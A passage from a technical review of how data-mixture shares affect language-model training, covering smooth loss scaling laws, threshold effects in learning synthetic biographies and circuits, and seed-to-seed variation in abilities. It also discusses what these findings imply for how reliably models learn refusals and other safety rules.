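Function fitting is now one of several approaches. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups it with methods that fix the mixture before training, as opposed to those that adjust it during training. Even methods without an explicit formula may depend on one. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that existing methods all minimise average loss under some implicit assumption about how loss depends on the shares. It attributes their inconsistent results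 to inaccurate coefficient estimates. A smooth formula can therefore have the right general shape and still lead to a poor mixture.

### A theory of why the loss is smooth

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive a formula from assumptions about what a model learns. They treat each source as a long list of skills, a few common and most rare. Basic skills such as grammar occur in every source, but the rare ones are specific to a single source. A model has room for a limited number of skills and learns the ones that reduce its training loss most. Raising one source's share makes its skills more valuable, so the model learns more of them and gives up rare skills from other sources. How well it performs a skill it has learned also depends on how often it has seen that skill. Together these effects give

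$$L_i \approx c_i\, x_i^{-b_i} + A_i\,(D s_i)^{-a_i} + E_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the number of skills learned from source $i$ and $D$ is the total number of training tokens. The first term is the loss from skills the model has not learned, the second is the loss from having seen too few examples, and $E_i$ is a constant. The shares of all the sources affect $x_i$, because they compete for the same room.

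Dai and Zheng fitted their formula and several older ones to results from 64 training runs of billion-parameter models on random mixtures of 17 sources. They held out some of the mixtures for testing. One of the older formulas, from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* by Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of tokens and each source's share of the mixture.

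| Formula | Average relative error | Average absolute error | Coefficients for 17 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Zheng, full | 1.53% | 0.034 | 85 |
| Dai and Zheng, competition for room only | 2.06% | 0.051 | 51 |
| Shukor and colleagues | 2.21% | 0.052 | 595 |
| Ye and colleagues | 6.99% | 0.059 | 323 |

The exponential formula has a much higher relative error than Shukor and colleagues' formula but only a slightly higher absolute error. This suggests that its larger errors were on sources with a low loss. All four formulas are smooth for shares above zero, and the best predicts the loss on an untested mixture to within about 1.5% on average.

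The theory also worked for larger models. Dai and Zheng fitted it to models with 200 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for one with 700 million. The larger model had a lower loss with that mixture than with the best mixture for the small model. In a second test, they fitted the theory at 122 million parameters and chose a mixture for a model with a billion. Their mixture matched the loss of one chosen with the formula of Shukor and colleagues, even though that formula had been fitted to data that included models of the target size.

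Other researchers are more cautious about extrapolation. *Data Mixture Optimization* cites earlier evidence that it is brittle, and models the uncertainty explicitly. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that existing formulas extrapolate poorly to large models and proposes one in which the effect of the mixture depends on model size. Mixtures chosen with this formula beat those from baseline methods on benchmarks, for models of up to 55 billion parameters (1.2 billion active at a time). The disagreement is about how far to trust a smooth curve at a new model size, and it leaves open whether loss can jump as the mixture changes at a fixed size.

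### Reasoning accuracy at intermediate shares

Loss is only an indirect measure of behaviour. In *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) measured behaviour more directly, by how often a model solved reasoning problems, though they did not measure safety. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters, on about 1.5 billion more tokens before any fine-tuning. Part of this data was the same in every run. The rest was a varying mix of five kinds of problem, and the shares below are shares of that mix only. They tested 30 allocations with five seeds each, for a total of 150 runs.

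| Kind of problem | Accuracy at shares below 10% | Accuracy at 10–40% | Accuracy above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 43.8% | 51.0% | 42.2% |
| Invented arithmetic operations | 51.9% | 74.7% | 50.4% |
| Formal logic | 39.6% | 58.1% | 40.0% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 57.5% | 81.2% | 78.2% |
| Puzzles | 6.1% | 13.1% | 10.5% |

For every kind of problem, intermediate shares gave the best accuracy. The evidence that accuracy falls at high shares is weaker than the evidence that it rises at low ones, because only one to five allocations per kind had a share above 40%. The shares also add up to 100%, so the decline may come from having too little of the other kinds rather than too much of one.

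Xu and Zheng described the rise and fall with a bell-shaped curve that has a different width on each side. When they left out one allocation at a time and predicted it from the rest, the average error was between 0.6 and 1.2 percentage points. For six further allocations that they had not used in the fit, the error was 1.0 to 1.8 points for four kinds of problem and 3.0 for the arithmetic operations. Reported standard deviations between seeds were mostly between 1 and 3.5 points, so most of the prediction errors were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The curve's flexibility calls for some caution, because when Xu and Zheng shuffled the results at random, it still peaked at an intermediate share for all five kinds of problem 64% of the time. A simpler parabola did so in only about 1% of shuffles, which makes the rise and fall itself more credible.

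A smooth change can still be steep. Xu and Zheng repeated eight of their allocations with a model half the size, using three seeds each. The model's accuracy on arithmetic operations was 55.9% when operations problems made up 5% of the data, 75.3% at 10% and 96.3% at 15%. The shares of the other problems also varied between these runs, so the operations data may not explain the whole rise. The result at 10% counts against a jump between two fixed levels, because the standard deviation across seeds was 3.1 points. It would have been about 20 points if some seeds had landed near 56% and others near 96%.

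Large differences can also disappear later in training. With no operations data, the larger model's accuracy on operations problems fell from 60.4% to 33.2%. After fine-tuning it reached 94.0%, compared with 88.8% for a model that had skipped the additional training. A developer who tests only the intermediate model could therefore worry about a drop that will be absent from the finished one. Such a drop also doesn't necessarily come from the balance between the five kinds. Replacing all the reasoning problems with educational web text lowered accuracy on the counterfactual problems from 83.6% to 29.2%.

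### From smooth loss to smooth behaviour

Safety behaviour may change smoothly with the mixture because refusals depend on the same token probabilities as the loss. If the loss on every source changes smoothly with the shares, the trained model probably does too, and so should the probability of a refusal. The smoothness of each source's loss is some evidence for this because that loss can jump, unlike the lowest total training loss, which cannot jump because it is concave in the share, as shown earlier.

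A good fit also limits how large a jump in these losses could be. The made-up misalignment rates from earlier jump from 0% to 40% at a share of 0.38. The closest exponential curve through the six tested shares is almost a straight line, and it misses the results on either side of the jump by about 15 percentage points. The formula cannot represent the jump, but errors that large would reveal it. Similarly, Ye and colleagues would probably have noticed a jump in the loss on books much larger than the average error of 0.007. A smaller jump could go unnoticed, especially if researchers reported only the average error and did not check whether the formula's predictions were too high for one mixture and too low for a neighbouring one.

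A large change in safety behaviour may cause only a tiny change in the loss. Suppose the first token of a reply decides whether the model refuses, and the probability of the correct token falls from 0.95 to 0.05. The loss on that token rises from 0.05 to 3.00. If one in 10,000 tokens of the test text is like this, the average loss rises by only 0.0003. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) retrained models of 1.17 billion parameters with three seeds and found that the loss varied by up to 0.0035 with one method of choosing the mixture and 0.0085 with another. A rise of 0.0003 would be hard to distinguish from that variation, even if the model had almost stopped refusing. A developer could avoid this problem by measuring the loss on refusals separately, as if they were their own data source.

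The theory of Dai and Zheng shows how smooth losses and abrupt changes can coexist. In it, a model either learns a skill or does not. Imagine two sources and room for 100 skills, with a loss on each source of 1 divided by the number of its skills the model has learned. (This ignores shared skills and the effect of seeing too few examples.) If the first source has share $s$, the model minimises its training loss by learning

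$$x = \frac{100\sqrt{s}}{\sqrt{s}+\sqrt{1-s}}$$

skills from it. That is 25 skills at a share of 0.1 and 50 at a share of 0.5, while the loss on the source falls smoothly from 0.04 to 0.02. But the model learns the source's 30th most common skill only once the share reaches 0.155. Below that it lacks the skill completely, and the skill accounts for only about 0.001 of the loss. A test of that one skill would show a jump where the loss curve shows none.

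The theory assumes that skills are all-or-nothing, but Dai and Zheng tested only its predictions about loss. A good fit therefore does not prove that individual skills switched on suddenly in their models. The next section describes experiments with synthetic biographies mixed into web text, which did find such thresholds for factual knowledge. Refusing harmful requests may not behave like one of these skills, since a model can refuse some kinds of request and comply with others.

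Some researchers predict both loss and test results. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* adds a second formula that estimates benchmark accuracy from the loss. Predicting safety from loss would need its own evidence, because two models with the same loss can respond differently to a harmful request. Ye and colleagues, Shukor and colleagues, and Dai and Zheng fitted their formulas to loss, and Xu and Zheng fitted theirs to reasoning accuracy. None of them fitted a formula to refusals or any other safety measure.

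Fitting such a formula to existing safety results is easy, but the fit may mean little. For the *Safety Mid-Training* experiments described earlier, the curve $0.23 + 7.77e^{1.56s}$, where $s$ is the share of general examples, matches all three success rates of harmful requests (in per cent) almost exactly, but only because it has as many adjustable coefficients as data points. The curve predicts a success rate of 11.7% at a share of 0.25, which a fourth training run could check.

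## Synthetic biographies mixed into web text

In Dai and Zheng's theory, a loss curve can stay smooth while individual skills appear abruptly at particular shares of the data mixture. Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for such thresholds directly in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They measured factual recall rather than safety behaviour, and found that a modest change in the mixture could determine whether a model learned almost nothing from a source or most of it.

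### Recall at different shares

Gu and colleagues invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Because the details were random, a model could learn them only by memorising them. The wording of a biography varied each time it appeared. They mixed the biographies with web text and trained models from scratch on 32 billion tokens, using the architecture of Pythia, an open family of language models in many sizes. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it completed the sentence with exactly the right detail.

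The 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up a share of 0.10 to 0.25 of the training mixture, and it recalled more at higher shares. Gu and colleagues report averages over three seeds for the shares where recall rose most steeply.

| Share of biographies | Average recall |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

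A model with 410 million parameters stayed near zero up to a share of 0.30 and reached 80% at 0.40.

The smaller model's recall appears to rise gradually. It increases by at most 20 percentage points between neighbouring shares and never jumps from almost nothing to its final level. The larger model's curve is steeper, at about 8 points for each 0.01 of share, but a rise between 0.30 and 0.40 could still be continuous. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they repeated few runs. An average of 27.5% could come from three similar models or from one good model and two that learned nothing, so determining whether outcomes are bimodal would require many runs at the same share.

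### Longer training and other measures

Recall depended on how often the biographies appeared relative to the other training text, not on how often they appeared in total. To test whether more exposure would raise recall at low shares, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model at a share of 0.20 for 16 times the usual length, or 512 billion tokens. It saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its recall was still near zero. The model trained at a share of 0.40 saw each biography only about 375 times, yet it recalled 40% of the facts. The 410-million-parameter model also recalled almost nothing at a share of 0.20 after four times the usual training.

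These runs do not rule out that the model would eventually learn the biographies with more training. The training time needed to reach a given level of recall rose very steeply as the biographies' share of the data fell, so the threshold could in principle be an extremely long delay. The difference hardly matters to a developer with a fixed training budget.

Exact-match scoring could also have made gradual progress look sudden. A model that gets each token of a four-token city name right with a probability of 0.5 produces the whole name only 6% of the time. At a probability of 0.9 per token, it succeeds 66% of the time. Gu and colleagues therefore checked the validation loss, which reflects partial progress, and found the same pattern, so the exact-match test did not create the threshold.

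The effect also extends beyond memorised facts. In another experiment, the training data contained worked examples of how to calculate the slope of a line through two points. The coordinates varied, so the model had to learn the method. Its accuracy again stayed low until the examples made up a large enough share of the data, then climbed quickly. Learning a method is closer to learning a rule of conduct than recalling a birthplace is, but the experiment didn't test safety.

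### How a model of limited capacity divides its room

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by analogy with the knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. Their theory assumes that training divides the model's capacity in the way that gives the lowest total loss. Let $M$ be the amount of information the model can store and $x$ the part used for biographies, which leaves $M-x$ for web text.

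The loss on web text falls as a power of the capacity available for it, so it equals $C + A(M-x)^{-a}$, where $C$, $A$ and $a$ are positive constants. The biographies consist of independent facts, each of which appears with frequency $p$ in the biography data. Storing one unit of information about a fact costs one unit of capacity and saves one unit of loss every time the fact appears. If storing all the facts takes a capacity of $K$, the total loss at share $s$ is, apart from a constant,

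$$L(x) = (1-s)\,A(M-x)^{-a} + s\,p\,(K-x), \qquad 0 \le x \le K.$$

Moving a small unit of capacity from web text to biographies lowers the second term by $sp$. It raises the first by $(1-s)\,aA/(M-x)^{a+1}$. The very first unit is worth moving only if the gain exceeds the cost at $x=0$, which means that

$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \frac{aA}{p\,M^{a+1}}.$$

Below that point, the model with the lowest loss stores no biographies. For small shares, $s/(1-s)$ is almost equal to $s$, so the threshold share is proportional to $1/(p\,M^{a+1})$. Doubling the frequency of each fact within the biography data halves the threshold share.

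The formula does not include the total number of training tokens, which fits the result of the extended runs. A model trained for longer sees more biographies but also more web text, so the comparison between them does not change.

Some of the smooth formulas for predicting loss are based on the same idea, which Dai and Zheng call capacity competition. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* takes its account of how a model divides its capacity from Gu and colleagues.

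### Why the formulas give a ramp

In their abstract, Gu and colleagues write that the best allocation "can change discontinuously" as the share or the model size varies. Whether it does depends on the shape of the web loss. With the power law above, the second derivative of the total loss is

$$L''(x) = \frac{(1-s)\,a(a+1)A}{(M-x)^{a+2}},$$

which is positive for any share below 1. The total loss is therefore strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that point moves continuously as the share changes. Each unit of capacity taken from web text makes the remaining units more valuable there. To justify storing more biographies, the share has to keep rising.

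Write $o = s/(1-s)$ for the odds that correspond to a share, and $o_c$ for their value at the threshold. Between the threshold and full learning, the gain and the cost balance when

$$\frac{x}{M} = 1 - \left(\frac{o_c}{o}\right)^{1/(a+1)}.$$

Suppose that the facts need 10% of the model's capacity, that the threshold share is 10%, and that $a = 0.283$, the value Gu and colleagues use for web text. The formula gives these results:

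| Share of biographies | Capacity given to facts | Facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 10.5% | 4.1% | 41% |
| 11.0% | 8.0% | 80% |
| 11.3% | 10.0% | 100% |

For the last row, a share of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.111, and full learning requires odds of $0.111 \times 0.9^{-1.283} = 0.127$, which is a share of 11.3%. The formula therefore predicts an onset followed by a steep ramp. This prediction follows from the formulas of Gu and colleagues, but they did not measure it. The term "phase transition" can still apply, since physicists also use it for continuous changes with a sharp onset, but these formulas do not predict a true jump.

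The ramp is wider when the facts need more of the model's capacity. With the same threshold, facts that need half the capacity are fully learned only at a share of 21.3%, while facts that need 1% are fully learned at 10.12%. A small set of facts can therefore go from unlearned to fully learned over a change in share too small for most sweeps to resolve.

The ramp formula can also reproduce the measurements for the 70-million-parameter model. With a threshold share of 0.29 and biographies that need 72% of the capacity, it gives recall of 5%, 27%, 44% and 58% at the four highest shares in the first table, compared with measured values of 7%, 28%, 40% and 58%. This is weak support, because the fit adjusts two numbers to match four results. If the biographies actually need much less capacity, the formula predicts a steeper rise than Gu and colleagues observed, and something else, such as unfinished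 training, must have spread the rise over a wider range of shares.

The gradual change would become abrupt if the web text also consisted only of independent, equally frequent facts. Each added unit of capacity would then reduce the loss on web text by the same amount, so the best allocation of capacity would switch all at once.

The other change is to make the new material useless until the model has learned all of it. In the example with 10% of capacity, the best model would then store either none of the material or all of it. The two options have equal loss at a share of 10.6%, where the best model would jump from one to the other. This jump is an exchange of minima, and it falls between the two ends of the ramp. Whether a behaviour changes gradually or abruptly may therefore depend on whether a partly learned version of it already lowers the training loss. Learning only some of a set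 of separate biographies clearly lowers the loss, but it is less obvious that learning part of a procedure with several necessary steps does.

### Model size and the threshold

The formula predicts that the threshold falls steeply as model size increases. With $a = 0.283$, doubling the capacity divides the threshold by $2^{1.283}$, or about 2.4. Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies that appeared at different frequencies within the same data mixture. For each model size, they found the lowest frequency at which the model still recalled the facts reliably. This frequency fell as a power of model size, with a measured exponent of 1.152 compared with the predicted 1.283.

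The measured exponent supports the main prediction that the threshold falls more than in proportion to the increase in model size. But the difference between the predicted and measured exponents matters over a wide range of sizes. For a model 100 times as large, the threshold falls by a factor of 368 with the predicted exponent and 201 with the measured one.

The two sweeps described earlier fit the formula less well. They used 320,000 biographies for the 70-million-parameter model and 1.28 million for the larger one, so each fact was a quarter as frequent in the larger model's data at the same share. That should multiply the threshold by four, while the larger model size should divide it by almost ten. Starting from a threshold between 0.25 and 0.30 for the small model, the formula predicts one of about 0.12 to 0.15 for the large model, yet the large model's recall was near zero even at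 0.30. Too little training could explain the gap, because the formula assumes that training has found the best allocation and the larger model trained on each biography only a quarter as often at a given share. The extended run at 0.20 makes this explanation less convincing, though even in that run the model trained on each biography only about 200 times.

Because the threshold frequency depends on model size, small trial models can mislead developers who use them to choose a mixture. The measured exponent implies that the threshold is about 57 times as high for a trial model with 30 million parameters, the size Chen and colleagues use, as for a model with a billion. A source of rare facts could therefore look useless in the trials but be valuable in the full-scale model. A developer who raises the source's share until the small model learns it could also include far more of it than the large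 model needs.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on size. The study pre-trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with artificial tasks inserted. The tasks were modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) and comparing tokens according to a hidden order. They appeared at rates from about 1,000 examples per training step to one example every ten steps. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did. The larger models also did well on unseen examples, so they had learned the underlying structure and not just memorised the training examples.

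### Improving recall by removing biographies

According to the capacity formula, a developer can keep the share of biographies fixed and still cross the threshold by dropping some biographies and repeating the rest more often. If the developer keeps a quarter of them, each remaining fact appears four times as often, and the threshold, expressed as odds, falls to a quarter of its former value.

Gu and colleagues found that randomly subsampling the biographies let a model recall many of the remaining facts, when it had recalled almost none from the full set. Recall was still good when they kept 56.25% of the biographies but collapsed when they kept 62.5%, even though the frequency of each remaining biography differed by only 10% between the two settings.

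A collapse this sharp is still compatible with a ramp. Under the formula, the whole change can fit into a 10% difference in frequency if the remaining biographies need less than about 8% of the model's capacity. That is far from the 72% that matched the smaller model's results, which is a reason not to take either estimate literally. Runs that kept percentages between 56.25% and 62.5% would show whether recall has intermediate values.

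The result also shows that a source's share of the mixture doesn't fully describe the training data. Two mixtures that are both 20% biographies can have opposite effects, depending on how many distinct facts the biographies cover. A sweep that raises the share by adding new examples could therefore give a different curve from one that repeats the same examples.

### A dispute over the cause

In *The Kinetics of Training*, independent researcher Lei Dong (2026) disputes the capacity explanation, arguing that the threshold is a fold in the training dynamics, not a change in which allocation of capacity is best. The argument concerns circuits, small groups of network components that produce an ability only when they work together. If a half-built circuit is useless, training on the relevant examples barely strengthens it, while training on everything else weakens it. The fold occurs at a critical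 share of relevant examples, below which the finished circuit has no stable state.

Dong tested this by continuing to train published Pythia models on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. Some models formed a circuit that continues a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the first time. In the 70-million-parameter model, the circuit formed in none of 12 runs when repeated passages made up 26% or less of the mix, and in four of five runs when they made up 28%. At 20%, it did not form even when each training step used eight times as many tokens.

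This interval is much narrower than the one in the biography experiment, and each run either formed the circuit or did not. But Dong's runs had a limited length, and the time to form the circuit grew rapidly near the critical share, so some runs just below 0.28 might have formed it with more training. The threshold also depended less on model size than the capacity formula predicts. It fell from about 0.27 for models with 70 million parameters to 0.17 for models with 410 million, whereas the formula predicts an almost tenfold drop for facts of a fixed frequency.

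These results do not refute Gu and colleagues' explanation for biographies, because Dong did not train on any. A model that has stored half of the biographies can answer questions about that half, but half a circuit may do nothing. Both accounts could therefore be right, each about a different kind of learning. This fits the earlier calculation, where the ramp became a jump once partial learning had no value.

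They also agree that the rest of the data matters. In a small artificial task, Dong found no threshold when the filler was random tokens, which a model cannot learn to predict. A threshold appeared when the filler contained more copying skills than the model had room for, so it always had something left to learn. Web text is much more like the second filler, since a model never finishes learning it.

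One explanation, from Huang and colleagues, is that an update from a rare task partly overwrites what a small model has learned from common tasks. The next updates from the common tasks then undo the rare task's update, so the model starts almost from nothing when the rare task next appears. In their account, a larger model learns the common tasks well enough that they produce only weak updates, so it keeps its progress on the rare task.

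They tested this by changing the spacing of the examples but not their number. The models learned the task less well when the examples came in batches with long gaps between them than when they were evenly spaced. The static capacity formula cannot explain that difference, because the share is the same in both cases. A developer who wants a model to retain something rare should therefore consider when the examples appear as well as how many there are.

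### From facts to rules of conduct

A model might fail to learn a safety rule for the same reason that it fails to learn a biography. In the capacity formula, the value of storing a rarely shown response to an unusual kind of dangerous request depends on how often the response appears and how much loss it saves, not on how serious the harm is. The model would store an equally compact piece of sports trivia before a rule that prevents a disaster if the rule appeared once in ten million tokens and the trivia appeared a hundred times as often.

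Such a rule would probably need only a tiny part of a model's capacity. By the ramp calculation, it would then go from absent to fully learned over a very small range of data shares. If developers slightly reduced the share of data containing the rule, perhaps to make room for more code, the next model might not learn it at all. A general safety test with few questions about the rule could easily miss the difference.

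By the same reasoning, a general collapse of refusals is less likely. Many examples teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and learning from one helps it learn from the others, which isn't true of random birthplaces. A model can often respond correctly to a request that wasn't in its training data because the request resembles others that were. The threshold for a widely shared rule should therefore be far lower than for an isolated one, but neither Gu and colleagues nor Dong tested this.

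A model below the threshold might also appear to have learned the rule. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that models learning to compare two things first rely on shortcuts, such as how frequent each name is or which one comes first. Small experimental models did not learn the correct method when examples of the task were too sparse. In OLMo-2, an open family of models trained on natural text, the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters used a shortcut throughout training. The 13-billion-parameter model found the correct method after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model found it after about 400 billion. By analogy, a model that has seen too few examples of a safety rule might refuse whenever it encounters an alarming word, and so pass an easy test but fail to refuse a dangerous request in neutral language.

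Honesty is more directly connected to recall. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider a model that must tell true claims from a much larger number of plausible false ones, with no pattern to help it. They prove that if the model retains at most $R$ units of information per fact and accepts every true claim, it must also accept at least a fraction $e^{-R}$ of the false ones. For $R = 2$, that is 13.5%. A stricter standard of confidence would reject more false claims but also some true ones, so a model with too little capacity to store a set of facts can avoid false statements about them only by withholding some correct answers.

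Developers also teach much of a model's safety behaviour in fine-tuning, which differs from the biography experiments. Fine-tuning datasets are small and can consist largely of safety examples, so the share of these examples may be far above any such threshold. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already has many relevant abilities, whereas Gu and colleagues trained theirs from random weights. Their threshold is therefore most relevant to rare safety material in pre-training. A direct test could replace the biographies with invented rules of conduct, vary their share and number separately, and measure whether the models follow the rules in new situations.

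## Eighty training runs at each share of exam questions

Researchers have also disputed whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues reported abilities that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly above a certain model size. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps came from the scoring rule. This dispute is relevant to safety behaviour because safety scores also depend on scoring rules, and because one attempt to resolve it varied the share of a data source and trained as many as 80 models at each share.

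### How a scoring rule can make a change look sudden

The effect of exact-match scoring, mentioned earlier for city names, grows with the length of the answer. If all 20 tokens of an answer have to be right, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.90 gets 12% of answers right. At 0.95 it gets 36%, and at 0.99 it gets 82%, so raising per-token accuracy by the last four percentage points adds 46 points to the score.

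Refusal rates can behave the same way. The log-odds of refusing are the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability of refusing and its probability of complying. If the log-odds fall evenly from 4 to −4, the refusal rate falls from 98% to 2%, with most of the drop in the middle.

| Log-odds of refusing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% | 2% |

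In a hypothetical case where each extra 0.05 of some data source lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1, the first two steps lower the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, which a developer might dismiss as noise. The two steps around the midpoint lower it by 46. That drop is real for users, but a developer who tracked the log-odds would have seen a straight line from the start and could have estimated where refusals would fall sharply. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses a continuous measure of this kind, a log-probability margin, as its main measure because of the limits of judged rates.

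Both conversions are continuous, so they can make a gradual change steep but cannot create a true break. They also do not explain every reported case. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), Schaeffer and colleagues found that 8% of the tests with sharp breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, remained abrupt.

### Exam questions mixed into news text

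Most studies of abilities that appear suddenly train one or a few models of each size. Zhao and colleagues wanted to see how much the result varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. Training large models from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they started from two published Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. In each run, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer, which produces the token probabilities, with new random weights. They then trained the whole model further on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

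The researchers trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model 80 times on each data mixture, using a different random seed each time, and measured its accuracy on the exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the 80 models scored close to zero. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one still near zero and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better.

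Guessing would score about 25%, so a score near zero means that a model did not reply with one of the four options. The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned the answer format, although some models in the upper cluster also recovered a little of their knowledge. The experiment therefore tested how models respond more than which facts they know. Refusing is also a way of responding, so the result is somewhat more relevant to safety than a result about recalling invented birthplaces would be, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure refusals.

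The larger model did better with less exam data. At a share of 10%, where the smaller model's runs split, all of the larger model's runs scored around chance or above. Its runs split at lower shares. Model size may not be the only reason, because the larger model went through the training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so it had more training on exam questions at the same share. The number of runs is also uncertain, because the main text gives 80 seeds per mixture for both models, while an appendix gives 20 for the larger one.

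Ordinary fine-tuning might produce less variation than this experiment, because developers usually start every run from the same weights and only the order of the examples changes. But Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Dodge and others that found starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the variation in performance. Resetting the last layers may therefore exaggerate the split, but runs with identical starting weights can still differ considerably.

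### Clusters in a continuous measure

A steep scoring rule can produce two clusters even when the underlying differences between runs have a single peak. Suppose the log-odds of refusing are normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. About 23% of the models would then refuse less than 10% of the time and another 23% more than 90% of the time, but only 11% would refuse between 40% and 60% of the time. A histogram of refusal rates would show a peak at each end, even though the models do not come in two distinct kinds.

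Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring the loss on the exam answers, which has no cut-off. At the 10% share, the losses of the smaller model's runs still fell into clusters. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results lies from the closest single-peaked distribution, gave a p-value below 0.001. If the losses came from a single-peaked distribution, a distance that large would turn up less than once in a thousand experiments.

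At the 5% share, most models had the same near-zero accuracy, but their losses formed separate clusters. For this skill, the accuracy score hid differences between runs, the opposite of what Schaeffer and colleagues had described.

The distribution of overall training loss across the 80 seeds, by contrast, had one smooth peak. A developer who monitored only that loss would probably not notice that the runs had split into two groups.

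### Jumps in single runs and gradual changes in the odds

Zhao and colleagues argue that each run either learns the skill or does not, while the probability of learning it changes gradually. On this account, the jumps in single runs are real but do not mark a fixed threshold. The clusters do not fit two other explanations. If an ability became available at a certain model size or data share, runs with the same settings should do about equally well. If sudden abilities were only an effect of scoring, a continuous measure should remove them.

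The average over many seeds can follow a smooth curve, but the most common result switches from failure to success once more than half of the runs learn the skill. A sweep with one run at each share of exam questions will therefore often look like a jump. Suppose that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs learn the skill at five successive shares. A researcher who trains one model at each share has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success. In most of the remaining cases, the results go up and down. If two researchers each do this sweep, the chance that both see a clean switch at the same place is only 9%.

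The best evidence that the odds change gradually comes from small models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch to add numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. As the models became wider, the most common accuracy jumped at one point, while the proportion of runs with an accuracy above 20% rose steadily. The evidence on data shares is more limited. The exam experiment shows a split at a 10% share of exam questions and none above 20%, which fits either a gradual or a rapid shift in the odds.

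One change in the addition task was abrupt even across 200 seeds. None of the smallest networks could add the longer numbers. At a slightly larger size, some runs succeeded, and these were already highly accurate rather than only slightly better than the failures. This happened at a size well below the one at which most runs succeeded. If safety behaviour followed the same pattern, the first badly behaved models could appear at a data share where the average had hardly moved. They would also be easy to miss. If 2% of runs at some share turned out badly, there would be a 94% chance of finding no bad runs among three, and a 20% chance of finding none among 80.

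Averages can also mislead by combining how many networks learn a task with how well those networks do it. In a second artificial task, the models had to count upwards from one number to another over longer stretches than in training. As the networks became wider, their average accuracy fell before it rose, because the proportion that learned to count fell and then rose. The networks that did learn kept getting better with width.

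We would expect clusters if runs started at random points and settled into one of two minima, as in the one-weight example. Clusters could also appear if every run learned the answer format suddenly but at an unpredictable moment. Stopping all the runs after the same amount of training would then catch some before they had learned it, and those runs would learn it with further training. Zhao and colleagues trained the addition models until they had converged on the training data, so timing is a less likely explanation there. The exam runs had a fixed length, so either explanation remains possible for them. The difference matters in practice because a developer could fix a slow model by training it for longer, but a model in the wrong minimum would stay there.

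### Two rules that fit the same sentences

In safety training, a model can learn the wrong rule from correct examples. An experiment on English grammar comes closer to this problem. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, so a model could have learned either one.

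The training data also contained statements that the model only had to copy. Statements with a clause in the middle, like the one about the singing unicorn, favour the correct rule, while those with the clause at the end favour the cruder rule. Zhao and colleagues varied the proportions of the two kinds, used 80 seeds for each mixture, and tested the models on new sentences for which the rules give different questions. A model that follows the correct rule scores 100%, and one that follows the cruder rule scores 0%.

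Average accuracy rose from near zero to about 80% when the helpful statements reached a 10% share. At that share, individual models were split, some at 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Adding more helpful statements did not remove the split, and some seeds produced models that followed the cruder rule even when all the copied statements were helpful.

This result supports the idea of two competing outcomes, but it doesn't clearly show that the odds changed gradually. An average of 80% means that most runs learned the correct rule at a share of 10%, whereas almost none did at the share just below. The probability of learning the rule must therefore have risen steeply between the two shares, and only runs at shares in between could show whether it jumped. Zhao and colleagues' general argument allows for either a jump or a steep but continuous rise.

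Larger models applied one rule more consistently. With 90% helpful statements, most three-layer models scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule reliably. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. By analogy, a larger model might more consistently follow whatever rule it has learned, even if that rule leads it to behave unsafely.

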